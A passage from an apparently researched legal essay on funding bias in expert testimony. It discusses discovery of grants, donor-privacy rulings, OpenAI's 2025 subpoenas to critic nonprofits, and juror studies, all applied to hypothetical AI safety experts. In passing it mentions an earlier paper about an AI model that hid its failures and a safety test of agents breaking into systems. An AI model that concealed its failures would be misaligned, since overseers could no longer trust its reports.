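Readers could see some of this. The chapter cited the article, acknowledged in a footnote that it drew on that work, and thanked Burger for his feedback. Wentz and Horton had also co-written the article, so they were partly reusing their own text. But if the emails are as Pielke describes them, a lawyer with clients in pending cases kept working on the chapter after the committee had decided he should not write it, and "feedback" is a poor description of that. None of this shows whether the passages on extreme weather are accurate.

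The critics also have a good argument based on how judges use the manual. Gertner said she had read it "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me". Lawyers can question an expert like Regnerus in open court, but a fuel company cannot cross-examine a chapter that a judge has read in chambers, and may never learn that the judge relied on it. The people who write such a chapter should therefore have fewer ties to litigants than would be acceptable for a witness. The same reasoning applies to the manual's chapter on AI if judges use it in cases against developers.

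The National Academies kept the chapter online until August 7, then removed it while reviewing how it had been produced. By then President Trump had called the organisation's climate guidance "fraudulent", according to Mogensen, in *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge’s manual*. He had also ordered officials to look at its federal funding, according to Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. The National Academies stressed that the review was "not about the validity of climate science". A spokesperson expected it to finish by the fall, but news coverage in October gave no result.

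The timing makes the removal hard to interpret. The National Academies may have had real doubts about their procedures, and the emails suggest that they should have. But they also depend on the federal government for more than $200 million, by the attorneys general's own figure, and they acted weeks after the president threatened that money. If a grant can influence a climate lawyer, this threat could also have influenced the National Academies.

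A trial judge has more options than either publisher used. Friedman heard Regnerus's testimony and gave it no weight, and Moody found Levine credible but rejected one of his main opinions. The judicial center could have kept the chapter and added a note about Burger's role, or commissioned a response from a scientist who disagreed. Instead, it removed all 90 pages, including the explanation of the greenhouse effect, and gave no reason.

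### Expert B before a judge

Suppose a judge without a jury had to assess Expert B, whose institute gets most of its money from one philanthropy. The developer's lawyer would compare the institute's promise to "build the case" for compulsory testing with the message from Regnerus's funder. The comparison is fair, because both documents connect money to a conclusion before anyone has done the research. B has two answers that are missing from Friedman's account of Regnerus. The institute promised in the same application to publish evidence that a test did not work, and it later published a paper that led two developers to abandon a test.

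B also made a smaller version of Regnerus's mistake. Regnerus counted people as raised by same-sex couples when most of them had not been. Friedman found that just two out of 248 had spent their whole childhood with their mother and her partner. B counted three companies as running the safety test, though one company's version gave the agent nothing to break into. The evidence for the other two comes from outside the institute. The developer may still persuade the court that two companies don't make a standard, but that wouldn't prove that B is biased.

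B's experience would matter more than how B came to testify. If the philanthropy had held a seminar to find witnesses for lawsuits against AI developers, a judge who followed Moody would probably accept that as ordinary and then ask about B's experience. Someone who has run tests on agents for years would be in a position like Karasic's. A policy writer who has only read about them would be closer to Regnerus in Arkansas, and might be excluded before the court considered the grant.

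The comparison with these cases is weak in several respects. Friedman, Jones and Moody could all point to a large body of research and to professional associations that disagreed with the experts they rejected. Friedman called the state's witnesses a "fringe". AI safety has no comparable agreement about which tests a careful developer should run, so a judge would have less reason to treat B, or A, as an outlier and would find it harder to tell a weak opinion from an unpopular one.

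The legal questions also differ. The marriage and transgender cases were about whether a law was justified for everyone in a state, so broad claims about children or medicine were central. A negligence case turns on what one developer should have done before one release. The philanthropy's hopes for AI policy are further from that question than the Discovery Institute's religious aims were from the question in *Kitzmiller*. B's lawyer should point out this difference if the other side relies on that case.

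Finally, a claim for damages would normally go to a jury, and jurors seldom give reasons. Friedman's opinion shows that the study failed on its method as well as its funding, but if a jury rejected B, an appeals court could not tell whether the jurors objected to the miscounted developer or to the philanthropic funding. The trial judge would have to deal with that risk in advance by deciding which questions the developer's lawyer may ask about the grant.

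## Obtaining an expert's funding records

The cross-examinations of Experts A and B relied on the accounts of A's laboratory, an early draft of A's paper and the grant application from B's institute. Lawyers obtain such documents mainly through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand information from the other and, within limits, from outsiders. Federal rules require retained experts to disclose their pay for the case automatically, but a lawyer has to ask about research grants.

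### What an expert must disclose automatically

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which are separate from the rules of evidence, governs the report that a retained expert must sign before trial. Besides the expert's opinions and data, the report must include three items that help a lawyer who is looking for bias:

- the expert's pay for study and testimony in the case
- everything the expert has published in the previous ten years
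- every case in which the expert has testified as an expert, at trial or in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial), in the previous four years

The list does not include research grants. Expert A would have to disclose the hourly fee the defendant pays, but not the $2.4 million that developers gave A's laboratory last year. Even if A's fees totaled $50,000, the report would show only a small part of A's financial ties to the industry.

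Parties usually disclose even less about experts they have not specially retained. If the developer's safety engineer gave an opinion about the test, the developer would normally have to disclose only the subject of the testimony and a summary of the facts and opinions. It would not have to mention the engineer's shares in the company, though jurors would know who employs the engineer.

Rule 26 also protects most messages between a party's lawyer and its retained expert, except those about compensation. The committee that drafted this exception in 2010 meant it to cover both benefits such as further work if the client wins and payment to an organisation associated with the expert for its work on the case. If the defendant's lawyer emailed A that a victory would help the laboratory's next grant, the claimant would have a strong argument for seeing the email.

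### Finding the grants

The most direct method is to ask about grants at a deposition. The claimant's lawyer could ask A who funded each paper in the report's list of publications, how much of the laboratory's spending came from developers, and whether any funder commented on a draft. A subpoena, a formal demand for testimony or documents, could require A to bring the grant agreements. The side asking the questions normally has to pay the expert a reasonable fee for their time, so it makes sense to look up the public facts first.

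The claimant may not need A's help to get records of the defendant's own grants. A party can request relevant documents from the other party if the effort is proportionate to the needs of the case, and the defendant will have its own copy of any agreement with A's laboratory. A's other funders are not parties, so the claimant would have to subpoena them or get their agreements from A.

Public sources fill some of the remaining gaps. Papers often list their funders. Many medical journals also use a standard form for disclosing authors' other financial ties, but it covers only the past three years, so an older grant may not appear. Authors also leave things out, as the research on undisclosed industry ties among social media researchers found. Grant databases and funders' tax returns can reveal these omissions.

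If A works at a public university, the claimant may be able to get grant agreements under the state's public-records law without involving the court. Many of these laws exempt unpublished research. In 2014 the Virginia Supreme Court let the University of Virginia withhold the climate scientist Michael Mann's emails from a group that had requested them.

### How far state courts let lawyers look

State courts have mostly dealt with the narrower question of how much a party can learn about an expert's income from testifying. Justice Graves set out Kentucky's answer in *Primm v. Isaac* (2004). Rose Rhodus's employer had asked Daniel Primm, an orthopaedic surgeon, to examine her. He reported that she could work her normal schedule, although her own doctor had said she could not. The employer fired her after she refused to return to that schedule or see a third doctor, and she sued.

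Rhodus regarded Primm as a professional defence witness. Before anyone had deposed him, she demanded three years of his tax records, along with his reports and invoices for medical examinations of this kind. The trial judge limited the demand to 1998 but ordered him to produce part of his tax return, his invoices for litigation work, the tax forms recording payments to him, and his practice's daily and monthly accounts.

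The Kentucky Supreme Court reversed that order. Graves agreed that Primm's income from litigation was relevant to bias, but distinguished needing information from needing documents. Rhodus could ask Primm at a deposition how much he earned from litigation work and what percentage of his income came from it. His total income, including what he earned from treating patients, was irrelevant and might prejudice jurors against him. She could seek the records only if he gave evasive or incomplete answers, and a judge could then also exclude his testimony or make him pay her costs.

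Justice Keller partly dissented because he thought an expert's answers needed checking. Primm's testimony in an earlier case implied that he had earned between $83,400 and $370,500 from court-related examinations in 2001. A chart his lawyers gave the court listed his income from such work as between $543,750 and $725,000, for an unspecified period. Keller would have let Rhodus see the payment forms and a redacted page of the tax return. Keller has the better argument on these facts, because an expert who can give such different figures may not seem evasive to someone who has no records to check them against.

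Florida protects experts' financial information more strictly. Its Supreme Court approved guidelines in *Elkins v. Syken* (1996), which Graves discusses at length. A Florida lawyer may ask an expert for the fee in the present case, the approximate share of time or income that comes from expert work, and a list of past testimony, normally covering three years. But the expert need not disclose total earnings from expert work. The lower court had thought the permitted disclosures enough for jurors to see that "a defense doctor testifies as a defense doctor". Kentucky's court disagreed on that point and allowed questions about the dollar amount.

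Three years later, in *Allstate v. Boecher*, Florida's Supreme Court held that these limits did not stop a claimant from asking the opposing insurer how much it had paid its expert in other cases. The expert's privacy was a weaker objection when the party had the information.

California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, takes an approach closer to Kentucky's. In *Allen v. Superior Court* (1984), a California appeals court held that a trial judge should not have ordered a medical expert to produce financial records before a deposition without first finding that less intrusive methods would fail.

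None of these decisions concerned research grants. A grant goes to A's university rather than to A, so A's tax return might show a professor's salary and nothing from a developer. The lawyer should ask for the grant agreements for A's laboratory and a breakdown of its spending. These records are also less private than a tax return. Kentucky's rule of asking first would still make sense, and Florida's later decision supports asking the defendant what it has given the laboratory.

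### Subpoenas to researchers who are not witnesses

A party may also want records from a researcher neither side has called as a witness, perhaps because an expert relies on that researcher's paper. Rule 45 governs federal subpoenas to people outside the case. The lawyer who sends one must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden, and a judge must quash (cancel) a subpoena that imposes such a burden or demands privileged material.

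The recipient can also object in writing, normally within 14 days. The sender then gets no documents unless it persuades a judge to order the recipient to produce them. A researcher who wants the subpoena quashed usually applies to a court near home, but that court may transfer the matter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Joseph Guy's Motion to Quash Subpoena and for Protective Order* describes such a transfer from Virginia to California, where the judge handling the main lawsuit denied the motion.

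Researchers get some additional protection. A judge may quash a subpoena that seeks confidential research, or an unretained expert's opinion that comes from a study no party requested. The sender can overcome this by showing a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship, and by ensuring that the researcher receives reasonable compensation.

Courts have been most protective of unfinished work. In *Dow Chemical v. Allen* (1982), the Seventh Circuit refused to make University of Wisconsin scientists hand over notes and raw data from incomplete experiments on monkeys, which Dow wanted for a hearing about banning a herbicide. But in *Deitchman v. Squibb* (1984), Squibb, a manufacturer of the drug DES, sought records from a registry of cancers linked to the drug, and the same court allowed some access. Arthur Herbst, who ran the registry, was not a witness, but he had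 published studies that the plaintiffs' experts would almost certainly use. The court held that Squibb needed some way to test those studies and told the trial judge to find one that protected patients' privacy.

The First Circuit extended similar protection to interviews in *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998). Business professors Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie had interviewed employees of Netscape, Microsoft's competitor, for a book. Microsoft wanted the notes and recordings for its defence in the government's antitrust case. The court compared the professors to journalists, whose sources might stop talking if a company could obtain the interviews. It also noted that Microsoft could question Netscape's employees itself.

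Expert A relied on a publicly funded laboratory that had repeated the safety test. Like Squibb, the claimant would have a good argument for seeing the raw results behind that laboratory's published false-alarm rate. Its argument would be weaker if it asked for the laboratory's next draft, or for confidential interviews with engineers about why their companies skipped the test.

### Donors and the right of association

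Subpoenas about an institute's donors raise a constitutional objection that questions about a developer's research contract usually don't. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state had sued to stop the NAACP from operating there, and a state court ordered the organisation to reveal its members. The NAACP handed over other records but withheld its ordinary members' names, and the court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, reasoning that forced disclosure would deter people from exercising their right to associate, because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats.

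The Court applied this right to donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give its attorney general, in confidence, the names of their largest donors, which they already reported to the federal tax authority. The state argued that it needed the names to police fraud. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three, holding that it was not narrowly tailored to that purpose because California was collecting names from charities it had no reason to suspect.

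The Court's latest decision on the subject, in April 2026, concerned First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres in New Jersey. According to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026), the state's attorney general had demanded donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers in order to ask a sample of donors whether they had wrongly believed that the centres provided abortions. Americans for Prosperity Foundation had urged the Court to follow the precedent set by the foundation's own earlier victory, according to its *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026).

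All nine justices sided with First Choice. The subpoena had injured it before any court enforced it, because the demand itself would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). First Choice could therefore challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to order compliance (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026). The justices did not decide whether New Jersey could ultimately have the donors' names. They sent the case back to the Third Circuit (U.S. Supreme Court, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026).

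In these three cases a state made the demand. A developer defending a negligence claim is a private company, but an institute can still invoke the right against it, because a judge who orders the institute to name its donors is exercising government power. The Ninth Circuit accepted this in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), when opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage sought internal messages from the campaign that had promoted it. Once an organisation shows that disclosure would probably deter people from associating with it, the party making the demand must show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully tailored.

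Judges often address privacy concerns with a protective order that limits who may read the documents. The First Choice ruling makes that protection less complete. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that demands for donors' names chill association "even when those demands contemplate disclosure only to government officials" (quoted in Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026). A donor to a group that criticises OpenAI might worry even more about disclosure to OpenAI's lawyers.

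### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its litigation with Elon Musk to seek funding information from nonprofits. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI that February. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI called this a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising, and in August a judge let the company pursue counterclaims against him. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) counted at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits, most of them critics of OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit business. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee.

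One recipient was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff. OpenAI also subpoenaed its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers at his home during dinner. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI's conduct, reproduces all nine requests. Five concerned ties to Musk, and two of those also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. The other four went further:

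- documents showing every funder of Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, or possible changes to them
- all documents about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety that Encode supported, or its potential effect on OpenAI
- all documents about any bid to buy OpenAI or its assets

The Midas Project and Johnston also had to name every funder and produce all their documents about OpenAI's governance. Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly received a demand for everything it had on two other California bills.

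OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas publicly. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called the subpoenas routine and said lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. He added that the other nonprofits had also campaigned against the restructuring, which raised questions about who funded and coordinated them.

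Part of that explanation is reasonable. OpenAI was accusing Musk of harassing it, so evidence that he had secretly paid its critics could have helped its case. It also had some reason to suspect a link to the Future of Life Institute, because Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015. Even thezvi thought the request about Musk's contributions to Encode was fairly well drafted. But the explanation doesn't account for OpenAI's need for the name of every other donor, or for Encode's messages about SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk.

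Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and objected to producing its private communications. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin said that OpenAI had not responded since. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He told Field that The Midas Project's tax filing showed income below $75,000 for the previous year, which OpenAI could have looked up. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

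Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later opposed its restructuring, pointed out that Encode's brief had stated who funded it. Three of the other recipients had not filed a brief in the case. Page accepted that OpenAI was entitled to evidence from outsiders about harassment by Musk if its requests were well founded and narrow, but he thought these requests were neither.

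The subpoenas were costly even for groups that handed over little. Calvin said free legal help saved Encode thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The subpoenas are among the reasons other nonprofits' leaders are uneasy about OpenAI's foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

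The court did limit OpenAI's discovery, though not specifically over the nonprofits' donors. OpenAI had asked for an order making Meta produce documents about Musk's bid. Malay Mail (2025) reports that Musk's lawyers called OpenAI's demands "expansive" and irrelevant to the current phase of the case, which OpenAI disputed. On August 29, a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial matters for the trial judge, blocked further discovery about the bid and Meta's part in it and ruled that the subject had to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

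Apparently in the same order, the judge said the court was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". This is better evidence that the judge thought OpenAI was asking for too much in general than it is for thezvi's reading, that the judge was rebuking OpenAI over its demands on Encode. OpenAI served another subpoena on the Future of Life Institute on October 2, about five weeks after the order.

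No court appears to have ruled on whether any of the nonprofits had to comply. Once Encode objected, OpenAI needed a judge's order to get the documents. Kwon said in October that discovery had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

### Asking about the donors to B's institute

A developer facing Expert B would have a better reason to ask about donors than OpenAI had with Encode, because B is a witness and a funder's influence over B's institute could affect how much jurors should trust B. Encode had only filed a brief, and a judge can assess a legal argument without knowing who paid for it.

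That reason applies only to some donors. One philanthropy pays for most of the institute's work, so its grant agreement and any messages with B about the safety test are plainly relevant. Someone who gave the institute $200 has no realistic influence over B. An anonymous donor can't influence B directly if B doesn't know who the donor is, but the institute's director might know and could pass on the donor's wishes.

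The developer's lawyer could therefore ask B to name every funder that provides more than 5% of the budget, and to say whether B knows of any funder that owns shares in a competitor or is paying for the lawsuit. If the answers were incomplete, the lawyer could ask for the relevant agreements. Requests for every donor's name, or for everything the institute had written to legislators, would be much harder to defend under *Perry*. The public attacks on EA-linked groups in 2026 would also make it easier for the institute to show that exposure might frighten donors away.

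Suppose another 10% of the institute's budget came from a donor who had insisted on anonymity. The judge could read the name privately and tell the developer only whether the donor had a stake in the case. If the institute refused to name the donor even to the judge, the judge could exclude B's testimony or let jurors hear about the refusal. The claimant's lawyer should ask about anonymous donors before retaining B, while there is still time to find another expert.

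## How judges and jurors respond to funding disclosures

Experiments suggest that it is hard to predict how jurors will react when a lawyer tells them about an expert's grants. Some people trust a funded expert much less, while others ignore the funding. No one seems to have run an experiment in which mock jurors learn who funds an AI safety expert's research, so the evidence comes from studies of doctors reading about drug trials, mock trials over injuries, and research on how the public sees scientists.

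### Doctors reading sponsored trials

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes the design. Each trial had high, medium or low rigour, and its summary named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a large drug company as the funder, or didn't mention funding. Every doctor read three summaries, which together covered all three levels of rigour and all three funding conditions.

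The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in the rigorous trials. But at every level of rigour, they found company-funded trials less credible and were less willing to act on them. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School, this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. The editor of the journal that published the study also wanted doctors to judge trials by the quality of the full report.

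*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, defended the doctors on the grounds that readers can't tell from a summary whether the company withheld another trial with a worse result or compared its drug with a weak alternative. The Cochrane review supports this defence, because the standard checks on methods could not explain the bias it found. Some discount was therefore reasonable even for the most rigorous trials. But as The Incidental Economist points out, nobody knows how large the discount should be, so it is unclear whether the doctors applied the right one.

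Two European experiments found no clear evidence that readers trust research less when its funding is disclosed. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) asked 354 French general practitioners to each read a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials. Some versions left out the funding, some named the company, and some also listed the authors' ties to it. The largest difference in confidence was 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and it could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval -1.5 to 0.2). The study was large enough to detect only big effects, so it could have missed a modest drop in confidence.

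In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Those who read that a company had paid for the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, against 4.76 for the others. Yet when asked directly, the psychiatrists agreed strongly (8.0 out of 10 on average) that a company can influence a study's results, a general belief they didn't apply to this trial.

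They did find favourable results less credible, giving a trial in which the new drug beat the existing one 4.29 for credibility and a trial in which it did no better 5.10. But this gap was the same whoever had paid for the trial. A reader thinking about the sponsor's incentives would have discounted the company's favourable result but not its unfavourable one, as in the earlier example of a developer-funded researcher who reports that a system is unsafe.

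The results probably conflict partly because Kesselheim's doctors, unlike the French and Dutch doctors, knew the researchers were studying funding disclosures. Kesselheim's doctors also read several summaries with different funders, which invites comparison. Jurors are in a similar position because they hear from two experts with different backers, and a lawyer tells them that the money matters. A judge who reads a paper with a line about funding at the end is more like the French doctors and may overlook that line.

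### Highly paid witnesses

Jurors also hear about the expert witness's fee. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments in which mock jurors heard scientific testimony in a civil case. One experiment varied the expert's pay and credentials, and another varied pay and the number of past court appearances. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified often.

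The third experiment compared simple and complex testimony, and the hired-gun effect was most likely to appear when the testimony was complex. Cooper and Neuhaus attribute this to people looking for other signs of whether to believe an argument when they can't assess it. This is sensible up to a point, because a juror who can't follow the error rates of a safety test has little else to go on, but a high fee may only mean that many people want to hire the expert.

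Experts may be able to limit the damage by explaining how they reached their conclusions. The legal news site JD Supra recommends this and suggests that jurors then worry less about the hourly rate, though this is practical advice rather than an experimental result. Few AI safety researchers have testified often enough to look like professional witnesses, so even a rate like Stuart Russell's $5,000 an hour might hurt them less than it would hurt a doctor who testifies every month. However, Cooper and Neuhaus tested the effect of witness fees and did not test research grants.

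### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, they exaggerated more than when they could hide it. The people they advised allowed for the incentive, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

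The advisers may have felt freer to act on the incentive because they had been honest about it, a reaction psychologists call moral licensing. They may also have exaggerated because they expected a discount. The oncologist Aaron Mitchell suggests in MDedge's *Greater Transparency of Oncologists’ Pharma Relationships Needed* that public records of industry payments may have had a similarly perverse effect on doctors, though he was not reporting a test of this. In some other studies, patients trusted doctors more after hearing about their financial ties.

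The coin experiment is a better guide to an expert's published papers than to a trial, because nobody cross-examined the advisers or gave the listeners a rival estimate. If an expert exaggerates in court, the other side can read out the data. Readers of a paper have no such protection if Expert A lists the defendant's grant in it and then feels free to write a harsher conclusion about the safety test.

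### Company money, charitable money and declared values

Americans are suspicious of what scientists do under pressure from an employer, but they don't object to industry funding itself. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 84% were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information about their own subject, but 70% thought scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults, found that 52% supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46.5% for federal funding. People who support industry funding may still doubt the results of the research it pays for.

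AI researchers start at a disadvantage. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey in which Americans rated AI scientists 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, against 3.56 for scientists in general. They also thought AI scientists were less able to keep bias out of their work. The questions about trust and bias didn't say who pays these scientists, and many people may have pictured the engineers who build AI rather than the researchers who test it. If jurors already assume that AI companies pay AI scientists, they may have allowed for that tie before a lawyer reveals a grant, and may then discount the expert's testimony twice for the same reason.

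Liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. The Pentagon's attacks on effective altruism in 2026 came after these ratings and may have widened the gap for AI scientists.

No study here compares a company's grant with a philanthropy's. The doctors in Kesselheim's study trusted NIH-funded trials most, but the NIH is a government agency, not a private donor with a cause. In *Public perception of scientists*, Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) asked 1,005 Americans to choose between imaginary scientists as advisers to local government. Party allegiance and professional characteristics, such as field and type of employer, were prominent factors in their choices. A defence lawyer may therefore do more damage by linking Expert B to a political party than by reading out a grant total, so the judge has good reason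 to stop the lawyer from making that link.

The closest evidence on belief comes from *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017). The study showed 494 Americans a slide from a talk by an invented scientist about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics. The scientist stated a preference for economic growth, a preference for public health, or no preference, and concluded either that BPA was harmful or that it was not. Participants rated the scientist on a seven-point scale that combined honesty, competence and similar qualities. A stated preference for economic growth lowered the scientist's average rating by 0.75 points, compared with 0.31 for public health.

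If growth stands for a developer's interests and public health for a philanthropy's, Expert B might lose less credibility than Expert A. But most participants prioritized public health themselves, and the sample was younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. Expert B could lose more credibility than Expert A with a jury that had other priorities. The scientist in the study was also declaring values, not reporting a grant.

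Campaigning harms an expert's credibility less. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) found that 491 Americans thought a climate scientist who attended rallies was slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures, but no less persuasive. In a second experiment, 636 people thought a scientist who took part in civil disobedience was less competent than one who only taught and did research, and they also trusted the scientist's field less. Thürmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which opinion articles raised a scientist's credibility until the scientist recommended regulation. Expert B is in that position because B's institute advocates compulsory testing.

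Taking a political side can reduce trust in scientists who had no part in it. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that Donald Trump's supporters had slightly less trust in the impartiality of American scientists after learning that the journal had endorsed Joe Biden. Biden's supporters did not become significantly more trusting.

### Evidence about judges

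There is very little evidence on how judges react to funding. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) cites a survey of federal judges and lawyers, whose most common complaint about expert witnesses was that the experts gave up their objectivity and argued for whoever was paying them. So judges know about the problem, but they may not act on it, just as the Dutch psychiatrists knew about it and didn't.

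No experiment appears to have given judges the same expert report with different funders. Court rulings can't show how much funding sways judges, because no two cases differ only in who paid. Justice Souter declined to rely on research funded by Exxon and Judge O'Malley admitted a paid neurologist's articles, but the cases involved different science and were at different stages. A judge also has to hear about a grant before keeping it from the jury, and in a trial without a jury the same judge then decides how much to believe the expert.

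### Answering the attack in court

Expert A's lawyer can bring up the funding before the claimant's lawyer does, by asking A open questions on direct examination such as "Who pays for your laboratory's research?" and "What say did the defendant have in this paper?" Psychologists call this stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested it on 148 students who heard a mock negligence trial. Damaging facts about the plaintiff's key witness had significantly less effect when the witness revealed them than when the defendant's lawyer did, apparently because the witness seemed more credible.

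Disclosing the funding first is the best-tested answer that A and B can give on their own, though Kotowski notes in a dissertation on the technique that past results were often inconsistent. It works by making jurors like the witness's candour, which is not evidence of whether the grant affected the research. If A's conclusion was slanted, jurors could discount it too little because A disclosed the grant first. B's lawyer should also get a ruling on the philanthropy before trial, to avoid volunteering a tie to effective altruism that the judge would have excluded.

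A second answer is to show jurors findings that displeased the funder. Elliott and colleagues provide some indirect support for this, in results they call exploratory. Among participants who put public health first, scientists lost fewer points when their conclusions went against their own priorities. A scientist who also put public health first lost 0.63 points after concluding that BPA was harmful, but only 0.04 after concluding that it was not. A scientist who favoured growth lost 0.79 points after concluding that BPA was harmful and 1.16 after concluding that it was not. Participants who put growth first, however, marked the public-health scientist down by about the same small amount either way.

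In that experiment, people judged the unwelcome conclusion itself. Jurors here would be judging A's testimony about the safety test, which favors the defendant. A's older paper, about a model that hid its failures, shows that A has been willing to annoy the company, but it would persuade a careful juror more if the stakes for the company had been similar to those in this case.

There are strong arguments for releasing data and code, but no one has directly tested how doing so affects jurors. Kesselheim and colleagues recommended open protocols and data, and *Provide proactive reproducible analysis transparency with every publication* argues that openness would restore trust in privately funded science. Few jurors will open the files. They are mainly useful to the other side's expert, who can rerun the analysis and either find a mistake or have to admit there isn't one. Openness may also help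 A present the results in a form jurors can follow, such as a chart of every agent the test caught, missed or wrongly flagged. If Cooper and Neuhaus are right about complexity, a clearer presentation would make the fee matter less.

Replication by a team with different funders is A's most complete answer to the charge of bias, but the evidence that it persuades people is weak. *Norwegian Consumers’ Skepticism towards Smoke-Flavoring of Salmon* reports that some consumers in discussion groups said confirmation by independent research groups made a finding more credible. The study was about fish, and it did not measure whether such confirmation changed what people believed. A's lawyer should still call someone from the publicly funded laboratory if possible, because otherwise A would have to vouch for the replication of A's own work.

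### Blinded and court-appointed experts

A party can also hire an expert who doesn't know which side is asking. Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide adapted from Christopher Robertson's research, explains the procedure:

1. The lawyer gives a neutral intermediary the case file and the qualifications the expert needs.
2. The intermediary finds an expert who is willing to testify for either side, and passes on the file without naming the client.
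3. The expert writes a report, which goes back to the lawyer through the intermediary.
4. The lawyer decides whether to use it. If not, the other side will normally never learn that it exists.

Robertson and Yokum tested blinded experts on 275 mock jurors, who watched a video of a staged malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Jurors found a blinded expert significantly more credible, and calling one roughly doubled a side's odds of winning the verdict. Starting from 46%, that would mean about 63% finding negligence if the plaintiff's expert was blinded, and about 30% if the defendant's was. Robertson had proposed blinding two years earlier, so he had a stake in the result, but jurors were randomly assigned to versions of the trial, which limits how much that could matter.

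A later study, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), had mock jurors deliberate together. These jurors also found blinded experts more credible, but they talked a good deal about other facts and their own values. In a mock criminal trial, a blinded expert helped the defence but did not similarly help the prosecution.

Jurors have good reason to trust a blinded expert more. The Association for Psychological Science reported that forensic experts scored the same offenders differently depending on who they thought was paying. Blinding also prevents lawyers from interviewing experts until they find a favorable one. If only one qualified expert in five would support a party's case, a lawyer who interviews ten has about an 89% chance of finding at least one supporter (1 - 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for a single blinded review. Lawyers could raise those odds by quietly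 repeating the blinded review, so the intermediary certifies that the party consulted only one blinded expert.

It is too late to blind Experts A and B, who know who hired them. The claimant could have a third researcher review the test results blind, but this would hide only the client's identity. News coverage might identify the developer whose agent broke in, even if someone removed its name from the file. A reviewer who depends on that company for access to its models would still know which answer it wanted. So the intermediary would also have to ask about research funding, which could rule out most candidates in AI safety.

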